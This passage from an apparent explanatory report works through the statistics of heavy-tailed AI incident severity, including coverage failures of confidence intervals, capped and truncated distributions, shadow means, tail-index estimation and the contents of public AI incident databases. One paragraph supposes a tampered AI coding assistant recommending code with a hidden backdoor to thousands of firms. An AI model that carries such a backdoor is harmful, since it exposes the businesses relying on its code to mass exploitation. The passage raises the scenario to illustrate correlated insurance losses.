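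Drawing resamples much smaller than n repairs the theory, but Cornea and Davidson found those versions unreliable unless the database is very large.

### No interval works for every tail

A better formula cannot solve the problem without an assumption about the tail. Suppose we change the running example so that one incident in a million has a severity of 3 million. The mean doubles from 3 to 6, but 99.9% of samples of 1,000 incidents contain none of these new catastrophes and look exactly as they did before.

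Any method with 95% coverage for both distributions must produce an interval containing 6 in at least 95% of samples from the altered distribution. Almost all of those samples could equally have come from the original, so the interval must also contain 6 in about 95% of samples from the original, where the mean is 3. If the catastrophe has a severity of 3 billion instead, the altered mean is 3,003, and the interval must contain 3,003 about as often. Because the catastrophe could be of any size, a method that is valid for every distribution must give an infinite upper limit about 95% of the time.

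Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved the general theorem in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. It covers every sample size and any family of distributions that includes all possible means and all mixtures of its members. As Müller notes, it holds even if every distribution in the family has finite moments of all orders, so assuming a finite variance does not avoid it. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) includes a version for non-negative quantities, under which no useful upper confidence limit for the mean exists without further restrictions.

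An analyst can still calculate a lower confidence limit for mean harm. Counting every severity above 100 as 100 can only reduce the mean, and the adjusted data are bounded, so a valid lower limit for their mean is also valid for the true mean. An upper limit needs outside information. The analyst can assume that the tail follows a power law beyond some point, as Müller does, or use a maximum severity if one is known. Either way, the upper limit depends heavily on an assumption that the analyst cannot fully check against the records.

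### Comparing two years or two systems

Most readers of an incident database want to compare one year with another or one system with another. Suppose two years each have 1,000 incidents, all drawn from the running example's distribution, so the underlying severity is the same in both. Under the stable approximation, the two means differ by more than 10% of the true mean in nearly half of such pairs, and by more than 20% in about one in five.

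Which of two years has the higher mean severity depends mostly on one event. In about 78% of pairs, the year with the worst incident also has the higher mean. The figure is about 84% at α = 1.2, and it would be close to 50% for a light-tailed quantity such as adult height. So when mean severity rises from one year to the next, the worst incident of the two years usually happened in the second year.

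A significance test does not often give a false positive here. Subtracting one year's mean from the other's gives a difference with equally heavy tails on both sides, and in that case the usual interval has roughly its stated coverage. But the interval is wide. With 1,000 incidents in each year, the typical 95% margin for the difference is about 0.6, or a fifth of the true mean, so a real 20% fall in mean severity would often go undetected.

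Confidence intervals for comparisons between groups become less reliable when the groups differ in size, as they do if one system has far fewer users. Egger and colleagues tested a comparison in which a policy applied to only 2% of country pairs. At α = 1.5, the 95% interval contained the true value between 81% and 82% of the time for all three sample sizes, and at α = 1.2 it did so between 76% and 77% of the time. The small group usually lacks an extreme shock, so its average tends to be too low and its measured spread too small.

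Confidence intervals can also fail in randomized experiments. Chen and colleagues studied experiments in which researchers divide a fixed set of units between a treatment and a control. Suppose one deployment would suffer a catastrophic failure with system A and none with system B. If chance assigns it to A, the failure enters the data, and the interval is very wide and contains the true difference. If chance assigns it to B, the failure never appears in the data, and the interval is narrow and misses the true difference. As the failure grows relative to the other outcomes, coverage approaches the proportion of units assigned to A, which is 50% for equal groups and 20% if A gets a fifth of the units.

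Their simulations came close to these limits in the worst cases. Each used 4,000 units with symmetric Pareto errors, 200 artificial populations and 1,000 random assignments of each population. At α = 1.5, when a unit's errors under the two conditions were independent, average coverage was 95% for equal groups and 93% for a 20/80 split. In the worst single population, coverage was 48% for equal groups and 20% for the 20/80 split. When the error was the same under both conditions, the worst coverage for equal groups was 94%. An experimenter cannot tell from the data which of these situations applies, because only one of each unit's two outcomes is observed.

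Real experiments can depend this heavily on one unit. In the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, a randomised trial of American health plans, Chen and colleagues found that one of the 5,477 people they analysed accounted for about a third of the unexplained variation in second-year medical spending.

Percentage changes are ratios of means, and they have similar problems. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) tests several confidence intervals for such ratios on simulated data in which one quantity is Pareto-distributed and the other has its long tail in the negative direction. When α was below 2, intervals from two established methods contained the true ratio less than 20% of the time, although they were meant to contain it 90% of the time. Harm has no negative tail, so this test is harsher than a comparison of average harm in two years would be.

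### When the tail index is 1 or less

When α is 1 or less, mean severity is infinite, so a published average has no finite mean to estimate and tends to rise as records accumulate. For α below 1, the average of n records grows like n^(1/α − 1). At α = 0.8 the exponent is 0.25, so a database with 10,000 times as many records will typically show an average ten times as high. Readers could easily mistake this increase for a worsening trend.

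Some economic data appear to lie near this boundary. Egger and colleagues estimated tail indices between 0.8 and 1.0 for the largest stocks of foreign direct investment that one country holds in another. Estimates this close to 1 leave it unclear whether a mean exists.

For α below 1, Logan and colleagues' result holds without centring, so the ratio of the sample mean to its standard error approaches a fixed distribution instead of growing with n. When one incident dwarfs the rest, that ratio is about 1, and the Gaussian interval includes zero. Even with a very large database, a test could therefore fail to show that mean severity differs from zero, although every incident in it did harm.

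At α = 1, the mean can be finite if a slowly varying factor thins the tail slightly. Giné and colleagues construct such a case, with a tail close to 1/x divided by powers of log x and log log x, and show that the t-statistic grows without bound in magnitude. For one-sided harm it drifts downwards, because the part of the mean that a sample misses is much larger than the sample's scatter. Coverage then tends to zero, so collecting more data makes the 95% interval less likely to contain the mean.

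Comparisons between years also stop improving with more data. At α = 1/2, the rescaled sample mean approaches the Lévy distribution, which is the distribution of 1/Z² for a standard normal Z. The ratio of two years' means then has the distribution of (Z₂/Z₁)², where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normals. One year's mean is more than ten times the other's in about 39% of pairs, whether each year has a thousand incidents or a billion.

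## Why a finite variance may not help

No AI incident can kill more people than are alive or destroy more wealth than exists, so severity is bounded and has a finite mean and variance. The classical central limit theorem then applies to mean severity, and the coverage of the Gaussian interval must approach 95% as records accumulate. On this view, infinite variance comes only from extending a power law beyond the severities that could occur. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, raise this objection and accept its premise, since the amount of money in the world is finite. They still defend unbounded models because these often fit loss data better, and they warn that imposing a bound can give varying or even misleading results.

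The premise is right, but the theorem describes only what happens as the number of records grows without limit. Whether a ceiling helps someone with a few thousand records depends on how high it is.

### Capping the running example

Suppose one unit of severity is one death, and we remove every severity above 8 billion, roughly the world's population, from the running example. The mean is still 3 to four decimal places. With a cap of M, the mean of the squares is 3(√M − 1), which is now about 268,000. The standard deviation is therefore about 518, and the standard error of the mean over n incidents is 518/√n. With 1,000 incidents, the standard error is about 16, more than five times the mean. Reducing it to 0.3, a tenth of the mean, takes (518/0.3)², or about 3 million, incidents.

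A lower cap makes a large difference:

| Cap on severity | Standard deviation | Incidents needed for a 10% standard error | Without the cap, one incident in this many would exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.2 | 90 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 17 | 3,300 | 1 million |
| 8 billion | 518 | 3 million | 700 trillion |

How an analyst imposes the cap matters less. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, distinguish three ways to cut off a Pareto tail. The table uses the first, which discards everything above the cap. The second counts every larger severity as equal to the cap. With a cap of 8 billion, this raises the standard deviation to 598 and the number of incidents needed to about 4 million. The third is their own smooth transformation, which gives a standard deviation of about 512 and requires about 2.9 million incidents.

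Even 3 million incidents would not make the Gaussian interval reliable under the highest cap. Half of the variance comes from severities above 2 billion, which occur about once in 100 trillion incidents. An analyst with 3 million records would almost certainly have none of them, and would typically compute a standard deviation of about 26, although the true value is 518. The sample mean would be within 2% of the true mean in about 95% of samples. The true standard error is 10% only because it also averages over extremely rare samples in which the mean is far off, and the analyst could not detect that possibility from the data.

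Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky (2010), in *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world*, showed that whether a cap changes how sums behave depends on the number of incidents n multiplied by the chance that an uncapped severity would exceed the cap. If this product is close to zero, sums follow the stable law, as they would without a cap. If it is large, they follow the normal. The Gaussian interval is therefore trustworthy only when n is well above the value in the last column of the table, which is a million incidents for a cap of 10,000 and more than 700 trillion for a cap of 8 billion.

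Romano and Wolf drew 100,000 observations in the simulations that gave 68% coverage for a tail index of 1.5. The chance that any observation exceeded 8 billion was about one in seven billion, so a cap at that level would have left their result unchanged.

The objection holds when the cap is low enough for many incidents to reach it. Suppose a company's AI agent can issue refunds, and its software blocks any refund above 20 units. Without the block, about 11 of 1,000 incidents would exceed that limit. With those removed, the standard error is about 3% of the mean and the sample mean is close to normally distributed.

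### Truncated flights and tempered stable laws

Rosario Mantegna and Eugene Stanley introduced the truncated Lévy flight in 1994. It is a running sum whose steps follow a symmetric stable law with everything beyond a cutoff ℓ removed on both sides. The steps have finite variance, so the sum must eventually become normal. Mantegna and Stanley (1998), in *Modeling of Financial Data*, note that about ten terms are generally enough for sums of finite-variance quantities to become normal. For a truncated flight whose stable law has scale 1, the change comes at around

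n ≈ A ℓ^α terms,

where A depends only on α. Before that point, the centre of the distribution is almost exactly that of the stable law. With α = 1.5, a cutoff 100 times as high delays the change by a factor of 1,000. The exact shape of the cutoff matters little.

An abrupt cutoff is often unrealistic, and a tempered stable law replaces it with a gradual one. Its tail density is that of the stable law multiplied by exp(−λ|x|), so values much larger than 1/λ become very rare and every moment is finite. Matacz (1997), in *Financial Modeling and Option Theory with the Truncated Levy Process*, fitted such a law to half-hourly changes in an Australian share index. The fit had a tail index of 1.2 and a cutoff scale of 80 index points, which put the crossover at about 222 half-hours, or 19 trading days. Severity with a tail index of 1.5 and a cap of 8 billion would need hundreds of trillions of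 incidents to reach its crossover.

*The common patterns of nature* (2009) makes the more general point that variance is finite in practice, yet sums of a practical number of terms often look as if they follow a power law or a stable law.

### Finite moments without a cap

A sceptic could replace the power law with a lognormal, whose moments are all finite. Cyentia's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme*, a study of extreme cyber losses, offers some empirical support for this choice, since it found that a lognormal fits losses from publicly known cyber incidents well. How much the lognormal helps depends on its width.

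If the logarithm of severity has standard deviation σ, the mean is exp(σ²/2) times the median. The number of records needed depends on the squared coefficient of variation, which is the variance divided by the square of the mean:

C² = exp(σ²) − 1.

The standard error, as a fraction of the mean, is C/√n, so reducing it to 10% takes 100 C² observations. One fit to cyber losses has a mean about 156 times its median. That ratio implies σ of about 3.2 and C² of 156² − 1, or about 24,300, so a 10% standard error would take about 2.4 million observations.

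With fewer records, the average is usually too low. Romeo, Da Costa and Bardou studied lognormally varying electric currents through very thin insulating barriers in *Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables*. For moderately wide lognormals, they found that the most likely sample mean is far below the true mean until n is well above C². In the cyber example, the worst 0.1% of incidents account for 53% of all harm in the long run. About 37% of samples of 1,000 contain no incident that severe, and the expected mean of those samples is less than half the true mean. An analyst with 1,000 records would be better off in the running example, where the variance is infinite but the expected mean of the corresponding samples is only 10% below the true mean.

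Finite variance is therefore a poor dividing line for samples of realistic size. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) proposes a measure of how quickly averaging reduces the error at a given sample size. It is 0 for a normal distribution and approaches 1 as averaging becomes useless. When the sample grows from one observation to 100, the measure is 0.53 for a Pareto distribution with α = 1.75, 0.45 for α = 2 and 0.39 for α = 2.25. It declines smoothly as α rises, with no jump at 2, where the variance becomes finite.

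### Shadow means

A known bound can still be useful for estimating the mean itself, especially when the tail index appears to be below 1. The data then suggest an infinite mean, which the bound rules out. Taleb and Cirillo developed a method for this case. Let Y be severity, with a lower limit L and an upper bound H. They transform each observation into

Z = L − H ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)].

The transformation barely changes small values but stretches those near H towards infinity. With H at 8 billion and L negligible, a severity of 1 million becomes 1,000,063, while 4 billion becomes about 5.5 billion and H itself becomes infinite. Since Z has no upper bound, the analyst can fit a generalised Pareto distribution to its tail, with tail index α and scale σ. Reversing the transformation then gives a finite mean for Y above a threshold, here also written L:

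E[Y | Y > L] = L + (H − L) e^k k^α Γ(1 − α, k), with k = ασ/H,

where Γ(·, ·) is the upper incomplete gamma function. They call this the shadow mean, because it is not directly visible in the data.

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), the same two researchers applied the method to 565 armed conflicts. They rescaled deaths to the world population of 2015 and set the bound H at 7.2 billion. Among conflicts with more than 145,000 rescaled deaths, the sample mean was 17.7 million and the shadow mean was 36.9 million. Raising H to 9 billion increased the shadow mean to 40.4 million, and they concluded that the choice of bound hardly matters within this range.

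It matters more when the bound H is uncertain. If α is below 1 and H is very large, the shadow mean grows roughly like H^(1−α). With α at 0.63, as in the war data, doubling H raises the mean by about 29%, and multiplying H by 1,000 raises it about thirteenfold. World population, the bound for war deaths, is known fairly precisely. But the bound for the financial cost of an AI incident could be the assets of one company or the wealth of the world, which differ by far more than a factor of 1,000.

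The estimated tail index can add even more uncertainty. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) applied the method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC. They estimated the shape parameter ξ, which is 1/α, at 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52. Moving ξ from one standard error below the estimate to one above, with the scale held fixed, changes the shadow mean more than tenfold.

In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, Corral (2020) reanalysed the same data and disputed the power law itself. A lognormal fitted all 72 epidemics, and samples simulated from it were indistinguishable from the real data. The bound also had almost no influence on the fit, because the transformation changed even the largest death toll, about 138 million, by less than 1%. Corral also doubted that the record was complete, since it lists only one epidemic between 735 and 1485. He questioned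 why anyone should rescale a local epidemic by world population.

Corral's objection weakens the case for a shadow mean but does not make the sample mean reliable. His lognormal has σ = 3.6, wider than the one for cyber losses. Even with its lower cutoff of 1,000 deaths, estimating the mean with a 10% standard error would require data on about 36 million epidemics.

### What policy limits do

Insurance policies set written caps, which are often low. An insurer with a policy limit of 20 pays the smaller of the loss and 20. If losses follow the running example, its payments have a mean of 2.55 and a standard deviation of 2.9. With 1,000 claims, the standard error is under 4% of the mean, so the usual interval is reasonable for the insurer's own costs.

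The policyholder or the people harmed bear the loss above the limit, which averages 0.45 per incident, or 15% of all harm. This excess has the same tail index as the full loss, 1.5, so its variance is also infinite. The excess and the insurer's payment add up to the original severity, so the limit does not change the distribution of society's loss unless it changes how carefully people behave. An analyst who estimates harm from insurance payouts would miss the loss above the limit, which is the hardest part to estimate.

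Powers (2010), in *Infinite-mean losses*, concluded that policy limits cannot prevent infinite means. This cannot be true of a single claim with a fixed limit, because the payment never exceeds the limit, so its mean must be finite. An insurer's total payout could still have an infinite mean if the number of claims did. But an insurer with a fixed number of policies, each with a limit on its total payout, can pay at most the sum of those limits.

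That sum can still be very large when one failure affects many policies. The reinsurer Gen Re illustrates this with an imaginary insurer with 10,000 cyber policies, each with a limit of $2 million. The insurer expects ordinary losses of $50 million a year. Suppose 4,000 of its customers use the same AI coding assistant, and someone tampers with the underlying model so that it recommends code with a hidden backdoor. If attackers exploit the backdoor everywhere at once, the insurer could owe up to $8 billion. A lower limit of $100,000 per policy for failures of shared software would reduce its maximum loss to $400 million, and nobody would have to estimate the probability of the attack. If each of the 4,000 customers lost at least $2 million, they would bear the other $7.6 billion themselves.

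## Estimating how heavy a tail is

The number of records needed for a usable average depends heavily on the tail index, which an analyst has to estimate from the largest losses. An analyst with 1,000 loss amounts and no firm view of their distribution would usually plot the losses and then fit a model to those above a threshold.

### Plotting the losses

The simplest plot shows the survival function, P(X > x), with both axes logarithmic. The analyst sorts the losses from largest to smallest and plots the fraction i/n against the i-th largest loss. Under a power law,

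ln P(X > x) = ln c − α ln x,

so the points should lie near a straight line with slope −α. An exponential distribution bends sharply downwards, so the plot exposes a light tail quickly. It is much worse at confirming a power law. *Are your data really Pareto distributed?* (2013) demonstrates this with 500 draws from a lognormal whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. The 118 draws above 2 look like a straight line. The true curve steepens from a slope of about 1.3 at x = 2 to 2.6 at x = 10, but only about five draws in 500 exceed 10, so the bend is hard to see.

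Fitting a regression line to a log-log plot can give a tail index far from the true value. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew 10,000 values from a power law with a tail index of 1.5. (They report the exponent of the density, which is one higher.) Lines fitted to histograms of these values gave estimates of 0.39 or 0.19, depending on the bins, with small standard errors. Lines fitted to the survival function gave about 1.48 and 1.49.

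The mean-excess plot shows how far losses above a threshold u exceed it on average:

e(u) = E[X − u | X > u].

For a Pareto distribution, the mean excess over a threshold u is u/(α − 1), which plots as a rising straight line. In the running example (minimum 1, α = 1.5) it is 2u, so incidents worse than 10 exceed 10 by 20 on average. For an exponential distribution the line is flat. A lognormal gives a rising curve that bends very gradually, and *Are your data really Pareto distributed?* estimates that telling it from a Pareto line takes more than 10,000 observations. The right-hand end of the plot is erratic because each point there averages only a few losses.

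The mean-excess plot cannot reveal an infinite mean. A fitted line with slope b gives an estimate of b/(1 + b) for the shape parameter ξ = 1/α. This is below 1 for every positive b, so the estimate always implies a finite mean. In *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots*, Ghosh and Resnick (2009) drew 50,000 values from a Pareto distribution with α = 0.5 and estimated ξ as 0.9999, when its true value was 2. They also proved that when α is below 1, the plot approaches a random curve as the sample grows.

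*A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (Klar, 2023) avoids this problem by comparing pairs of losses. For every pair above u, the analyst divides their difference by their sum, then averages the results. This average exists for any distribution, and its true value stays constant as u rises only if the distribution is Pareto. That constant is 0.39 for α = 1, 0.29 for α = 1.5 and 0.23 for α = 2.

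*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) describes a plot that tests a chosen moment directly. It tracks the largest value of X^p as a share of the sum of all the X^p while records accumulate:

max(X₁^p, …, Xₙ^p)/(X₁^p + … + Xₙ^p).

If E[X^p] is finite, the ratio tends to zero as the number of records grows, so the ratio with p = 2 can be used to test for a finite variance. In the running example, the largest square makes up at least a quarter of the sum of squares on average, however many records there are. But a ratio that stays high does not prove that the variance is infinite. With 1,000 records from the wide lognormal fitted to cyber losses (σ of about 3.2), the largest square would typically make up about half of the sum or more, even though every moment of a lognormal is finite.

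### The Hill estimator

If losses above u follow a Pareto distribution, ln(X/u) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The Hill estimator takes the k largest losses, averages their logarithms relative to the next largest loss, and inverts the result:

α̂ = k / [ln(X₍₁₎/X₍ₖ₊₁₎) + … + ln(X₍ₖ₎/X₍ₖ₊₁₎)],

where X₍₁₎ is the largest loss, X₍₂₎ the second largest and so on. Its standard error is about α̂/√k. A normal confidence interval works here, although it fails for mean severity, because the logarithm of a power-law quantity has a light tail.

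Suppose the logarithms for the 50 largest losses add up to 33.3. Then α̂ is 50/33.3, or 1.5, and the standard error is 1.5/√50, or about 0.21. The 95% interval is 1.5 ± 1.96 × 0.21, or about 1.1 to 1.9. If the tail is a power law above the 51st largest loss, this interval is evidence of a finite mean and an infinite variance.

The interval is still too wide to determine the mean. If α is 1.9, a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 has a mean of 2.1, and the worst 1% of incidents account for 11% of all harm. The mean rises to 11 and the share to 66% if α is 1.1. Halving the width of the interval requires 200 losses from the same part of the tail, so about four times as many records.

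The Hill estimator also assumes that the power law has no offset. Suppose every incident in the running example adds a fixed cost of 5, perhaps for an investigation. The tail index is still 1.5, but the 50 largest of 1,000 losses now give a Hill estimate of about 2.1, which would suggest a finite variance.

### Fitting a generalised Pareto distribution

A generalised Pareto fit allows for such an offset. It models the excess over a threshold u as

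P(X − u > y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), for y > 0,

and estimates the scale σ along with ξ, usually by choosing the values that make the observed excesses most probable. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem justifies the model, since for a wide class of distributions the excesses approach this form as u rises. The tail is a power law when ξ is positive and exponential when ξ is 0, and it has an upper limit when ξ is negative. An analyst can therefore fit the model without assuming a power law in advance.

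The extra flexibility makes the estimate less precise. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, give the large-sample standard error of ξ as (1 + ξ)/√k, compared with ξ/√k for the Hill estimator. If 50 excesses give ξ = 0.667, the same tail as α = 1.5, the standard error is 0.236 and the 95% interval runs from 0.20 to 1.13, or from about 0.9 to 4.9 in terms of α. The same 50 losses are now compatible with either an infinite mean or a finite variance. With the same estimate of ξ, it would take about 385 losses above the threshold to exclude a finite variance (ξ below 0.5). Belzile and Davison also found in simulations that the fit performs worse when ξ is 0.5 or more, the range in which the variance is infinite.

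### How the answer moves with the threshold

A low threshold biases the estimate by including ordinary losses that do not follow the tail model, while a high threshold makes it noisy because few losses remain. The table shows the Hill estimates to expect from 1,000 records of three kinds. The first column of estimates includes one standard error, and the others do not account for sampling error.

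| Largest losses used | Running example | Running example plus 5 | Lognormal, σ = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5 ± 0.11 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.5 ± 0.15 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 1.5 ± 0.21 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.5 ± 0.34 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.5 ± 0.47 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The lognormal has finite variance and the shifted Pareto has infinite variance, but with 50 losses each appears to be the opposite. The trend across thresholds is more informative than any single row, since the lognormal's estimates rise with the threshold and the shifted Pareto's fall. However, once the threshold is high enough to show the trend clearly, the standard error is nearly as large as the trend.

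Analysts usually plot α̂ against k and look for a level stretch, but the plot may not have one near the true value. Ghosh and Resnick drew 100,000 values from a distribution with a tail index of 2, whose tail follows a power law multiplied by a slowly growing logarithmic factor. No choice of k gave a Hill estimate close to 2.

Estimates from real losses also vary with the threshold. For 2,167 Danish fire insurance claims, Klar's plot gives α = 1.40 at a threshold of 5 million kroner, 1.70 at 10 million and 1.82 at 15 million, though the confidence intervals are wide enough that all three values are plausible. Belzile and Davison applied 35 threshold-selection methods to 3,311 daily rainfall totals from Padua. Methods using a generalised Pareto fit gave ξ between 0.07 and 0.24, while those based on the Hill estimator and its relatives gave 0.20 to 0.51. They conclude that there is usually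 no "correct threshold", because the ordinary part of a distribution merges gradually into its tail. Analysts should therefore report estimates for a range of thresholds, since an interval computed at one threshold omits the uncertainty in choosing that threshold.

### The Clauset–Shalizi–Newman method

Clauset and colleagues proposed a procedure that chooses the threshold automatically and then tests the power law:

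1. For each candidate threshold, compute the Hill estimate and the largest vertical gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions above it (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). Keep the threshold with the smallest gap.
2. Simulate many data sets that follow the fitted power law above the threshold and resemble the real data below it. Repeat the whole fit on each. The p-value is the share of simulated data sets with a larger gap than the real one, and a p-value of 0.1 or less rules out the power law.
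3. Compare the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the data are under one model than under the other. A further test shows whether the difference could be due to chance.

To measure the uncertainty, the analyst resamples the original records and repeats the threshold search each time. The result can be much larger than the formula α̂/√k gives. For deaths in terrorist attacks, Clauset and colleagues report an uncertainty of 0.2 in the exponent, whereas the formula gives about 0.06 for the 547 attacks above their threshold.

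The procedure is objective, but its threshold is not the best one for estimating α. In one simulation in *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis* (2018), the typical error of the resulting Hill estimate was about 30% larger than with the best choice of k. Belzile and Davison note that the selected thresholds tend to be too high. In a deliberately difficult test, Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 observations in the power-law part to locate its start well, far more than the 50 in the worked example.

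### Power law or lognormal?

A high p-value in step 2 means only that the data are consistent with a power law. Clauset and colleagues drew samples of 100 from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, all above a minimum of 15. On average, the test could not reject a power law for any of the three. They also tested 24 real data sets, from city populations to solar flares, and found a power law plausible for 17. But their likelihood-ratio tests ruled out the lognormal for only one of the 24, the sizes of files sent over the web.

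The lognormal is so hard to exclude because its density is nearly a power law over any limited range. On logarithmic axes the slope of the density is

−1 − (ln x − μ)/σ²,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln X. When x increases a hundredfold, the slope changes by 4.6/σ². For the cyber lognormal, with σ about 3.2, that is a change of only 0.45.

Suppose an analyst compares the running example with the lognormal from the table, using the 50 largest of 1,000 losses. About 1.6 of the 50 should exceed ten times the threshold under the power law and about 1.0 under the lognormal, a difference too small for any test to detect. But a loss exceeding a hundred times the threshold is about 16 times as likely under the power law. The models therefore differ mainly beyond the range of the data, in the probabilities of the catastrophes that determine the mean. A reason to expect a particular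 mechanism, such as harm that spreads through shared software, may then be more useful than another statistical test.

### Fitting a stable law to all the data

To avoid choosing a threshold, some analysts fit a stable law to all the observations and treat its α as the tail index. This is safe only if the data follow a stable law. DuMouchel (1983) showed in *Estimating the Stable Index α in Order to Measure Tail Thickness* that otherwise the fitted α is not a robust measure of how fast the tail falls. α also sets the height of the central peak, and most observations lie near the centre, so the fit mainly matches the shape there.

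One fast method of fitting stable laws divides the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles by the distance between the quartiles. For a two-sided exponential distribution, which has light tails and a sharp peak, this ratio is 3.32. A symmetric stable law with the same ratio has α of about 1.45, so the method would give an infinite variance for a distribution whose moments are all finite.

The opposite error occurs when an analyst applies the Hill estimator to data that are stable. Weron, in *Levy-stable distributions revisited*, simulated symmetric stable samples of 10,000 observations. With a true α of 1.8, the Hill plot levelled off at about 2.85, and only the 50 or so largest values gave estimates near 1.8. With a true α of 1.95, the plot levelled off between 4.4 and 4.6, and no choice of k gave the right answer. For α of 1.5 or less, the estimates were close to the truth. McCulloch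 (1997), in *Measuring Tail Thickness to Estimate the Stable Index Alpha*, likewise found that stable laws with α as low as 1.65 can be expected to produce estimates above 2.

These overestimates occur because the power-law part of a stable law shrinks as α approaches 2. The middle of the distribution looks almost normal, and the survival function falls steeply before it reaches its final, gentler slope. Even with a million observations at α = 1.8, Weron got good Hill estimates only from the top 0.04% of the sample. A Hill estimate above 2 therefore does not prove that the variance is finite. This matters most for quantities that are sums of many parts, such as market returns or a large company's yearly losses. Severity per incident is not stable if its mean is finite, but its power law can also begin at severities too high to appear in a small database.

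### What incident records add

People often round losses to convenient figures, and the Hill estimator is sensitive to rounding near the threshold. Suppose the worked example has ten more losses at exactly the threshold value. Counting them raises k from 50 to 60 but adds nothing to the sum of logarithms, so the estimate rises from 1.5 to 1.8. When Clauset and colleagues applied the continuous formula to 10,000 whole numbers from a discrete power law with tail index 1.5 and minimum 1, the estimate was 3.46. For losses rounded to the nearest unit, they recommend subtracting one half from the threshold in the formula, which is accurate to about 1% for thresholds of 6 or more. Belzile and Davison suggest a more general remedy for data with many ties, which is to treat a recorded "5 million" as a loss somewhere between, say, 4.5 and 5.5 million.

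Missing small losses distort the tail index less than the mean. In the running example, omitting every loss below 2 doubles the mean but leaves the Hill estimate from the largest losses unchanged. The estimate is biased, however, if the chance of reporting keeps rising with severity inside the tail. If that chance grows like x^δ, where x is the size of the loss, the recorded tail index is α − δ. If a loss ten times as large is twice as likely to be recorded, δ is about 0.3, and a true index of 1.8 appears as 1.5. Selective reporting can therefore make it seem less certain that a finite mean is finite, or make a finite variance look infinite.

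A classic list of 40 wind-storm losses that Klar reanalysed has two defects, as it rounds losses to the nearest million dollars and omits those below 2 million. Earlier tests had found no evidence against a Pareto distribution, with estimates of α between 0.6 and 0.8. In Klar's plot, α rises from 0.79 for the full list to 1.26 for the 15 largest losses and 2.89 for the 10 largest, which is evidence against a single Pareto distribution.

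Mixtures of incident types can produce a similar drift in either direction. Suppose nine incidents in ten come from a Pareto distribution with α = 3, and the rest come from the running example. The tail index of the mixture is still 1.5, but the 50 largest of 1,000 losses would give a Hill estimate of about 2.2, and the 10 largest about 1.8. If the heavier-tailed type becomes more common, the estimate falls even though neither type has changed. Fitting the types separately would help, but it leaves fewer large losses for each fit.

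### Why severity ratings carry no tail index

A tail index describes how probability falls as harm is multiplied, but an ordered rating does not record how many times greater the harm is at one level than at the level below. Suppose severity X follows the running example and an assessor divides it into five levels. Replacing X with X², which has a tail index of 0.75, or with ln X, which has an exponential tail, leaves every incident's rating unchanged if the assessor moves the boundaries between levels to match. The ratings are therefore equally compatible with an infinite mean, an infinite variance or a light tail, and collecting more of them cannot show which is correct.

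Treating severity labels from 1 to 5 as amounts of harm does not help estimate the tail, because their variance is at most 4 however harmful the incidents are. If the analyst instead assigns a weight to each level, the choice of weights determines the tail index. Suppose the number of incidents at or above each level is a tenth of the number at or above the level below. If each step up multiplies harm by ten, the tail index is 1, which implies an infinite mean. If each step multiplies harm by three, the index is ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1, which implies a finite variance.

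Ratings are informative about the tail only if the boundaries between levels are known amounts. Suppose level 4 begins at $1 million and level 5 at $10 million, and 6 of the 200 incidents at level 4 or above are at level 5. If a power law holds over that range, α is log₁₀(200/6), or about 1.5. The ratings still give no information about how losses above $10 million are distributed, because losses of $11 million and $11 billion are both rated level 5.

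## What AI incident records say about severity

The main public records of AI incidents contain few loss amounts. They mostly describe severity with ratings, which can't be used to estimate a tail index unless the boundaries between levels are known amounts. To get a severity trend from these records, analysts usually have to average the ratings or convert them into weights. The trend then depends on how the levels are defined and which incidents were recorded.

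### What the databases hold

The public and subject experts submit reports, largely from the news media, to the AI Incident Database, whose editors group reports of the same event into one incident. The AIAAIC Repository is a similar curated collection. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups news articles on a larger scale and also includes hazards, which are events that could have caused harm but have not. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues merged the three sources and removed duplicates and events without actual harm. That left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, 6,129 of them from the OECD monitor. The researchers labelled each incident by type of risk, who suffered the harm, where the harm arose and which organisation provided or deployed the system, but they did not label the amount of harm.

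News reports sometimes give the amount of harm, such as the $25.6 million scam loss mentioned in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes software that uses a language model to try to extract such figures from the reports of each incident. The extracted figures give a lower bound on the trend for one question at a time, such as injuries from autonomous vehicles.

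Incident reports often leave it uncertain how much harm occurred. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and concludes that some uncertainty about the extent and severity of harm is unavoidable. *AI Harmonics* notes that the database's curators often rate the same incident differently.

Some ratings measure more than actual harm. One scale on the AI Incident Database counts near misses, so an event that almost killed a few people is rated "severe", as is one that did kill them. On that scale, the database lists 6 incidents as severe, 12 as moderate, 19 as minor and 16 as unclear.

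### The levels of MIT's scale

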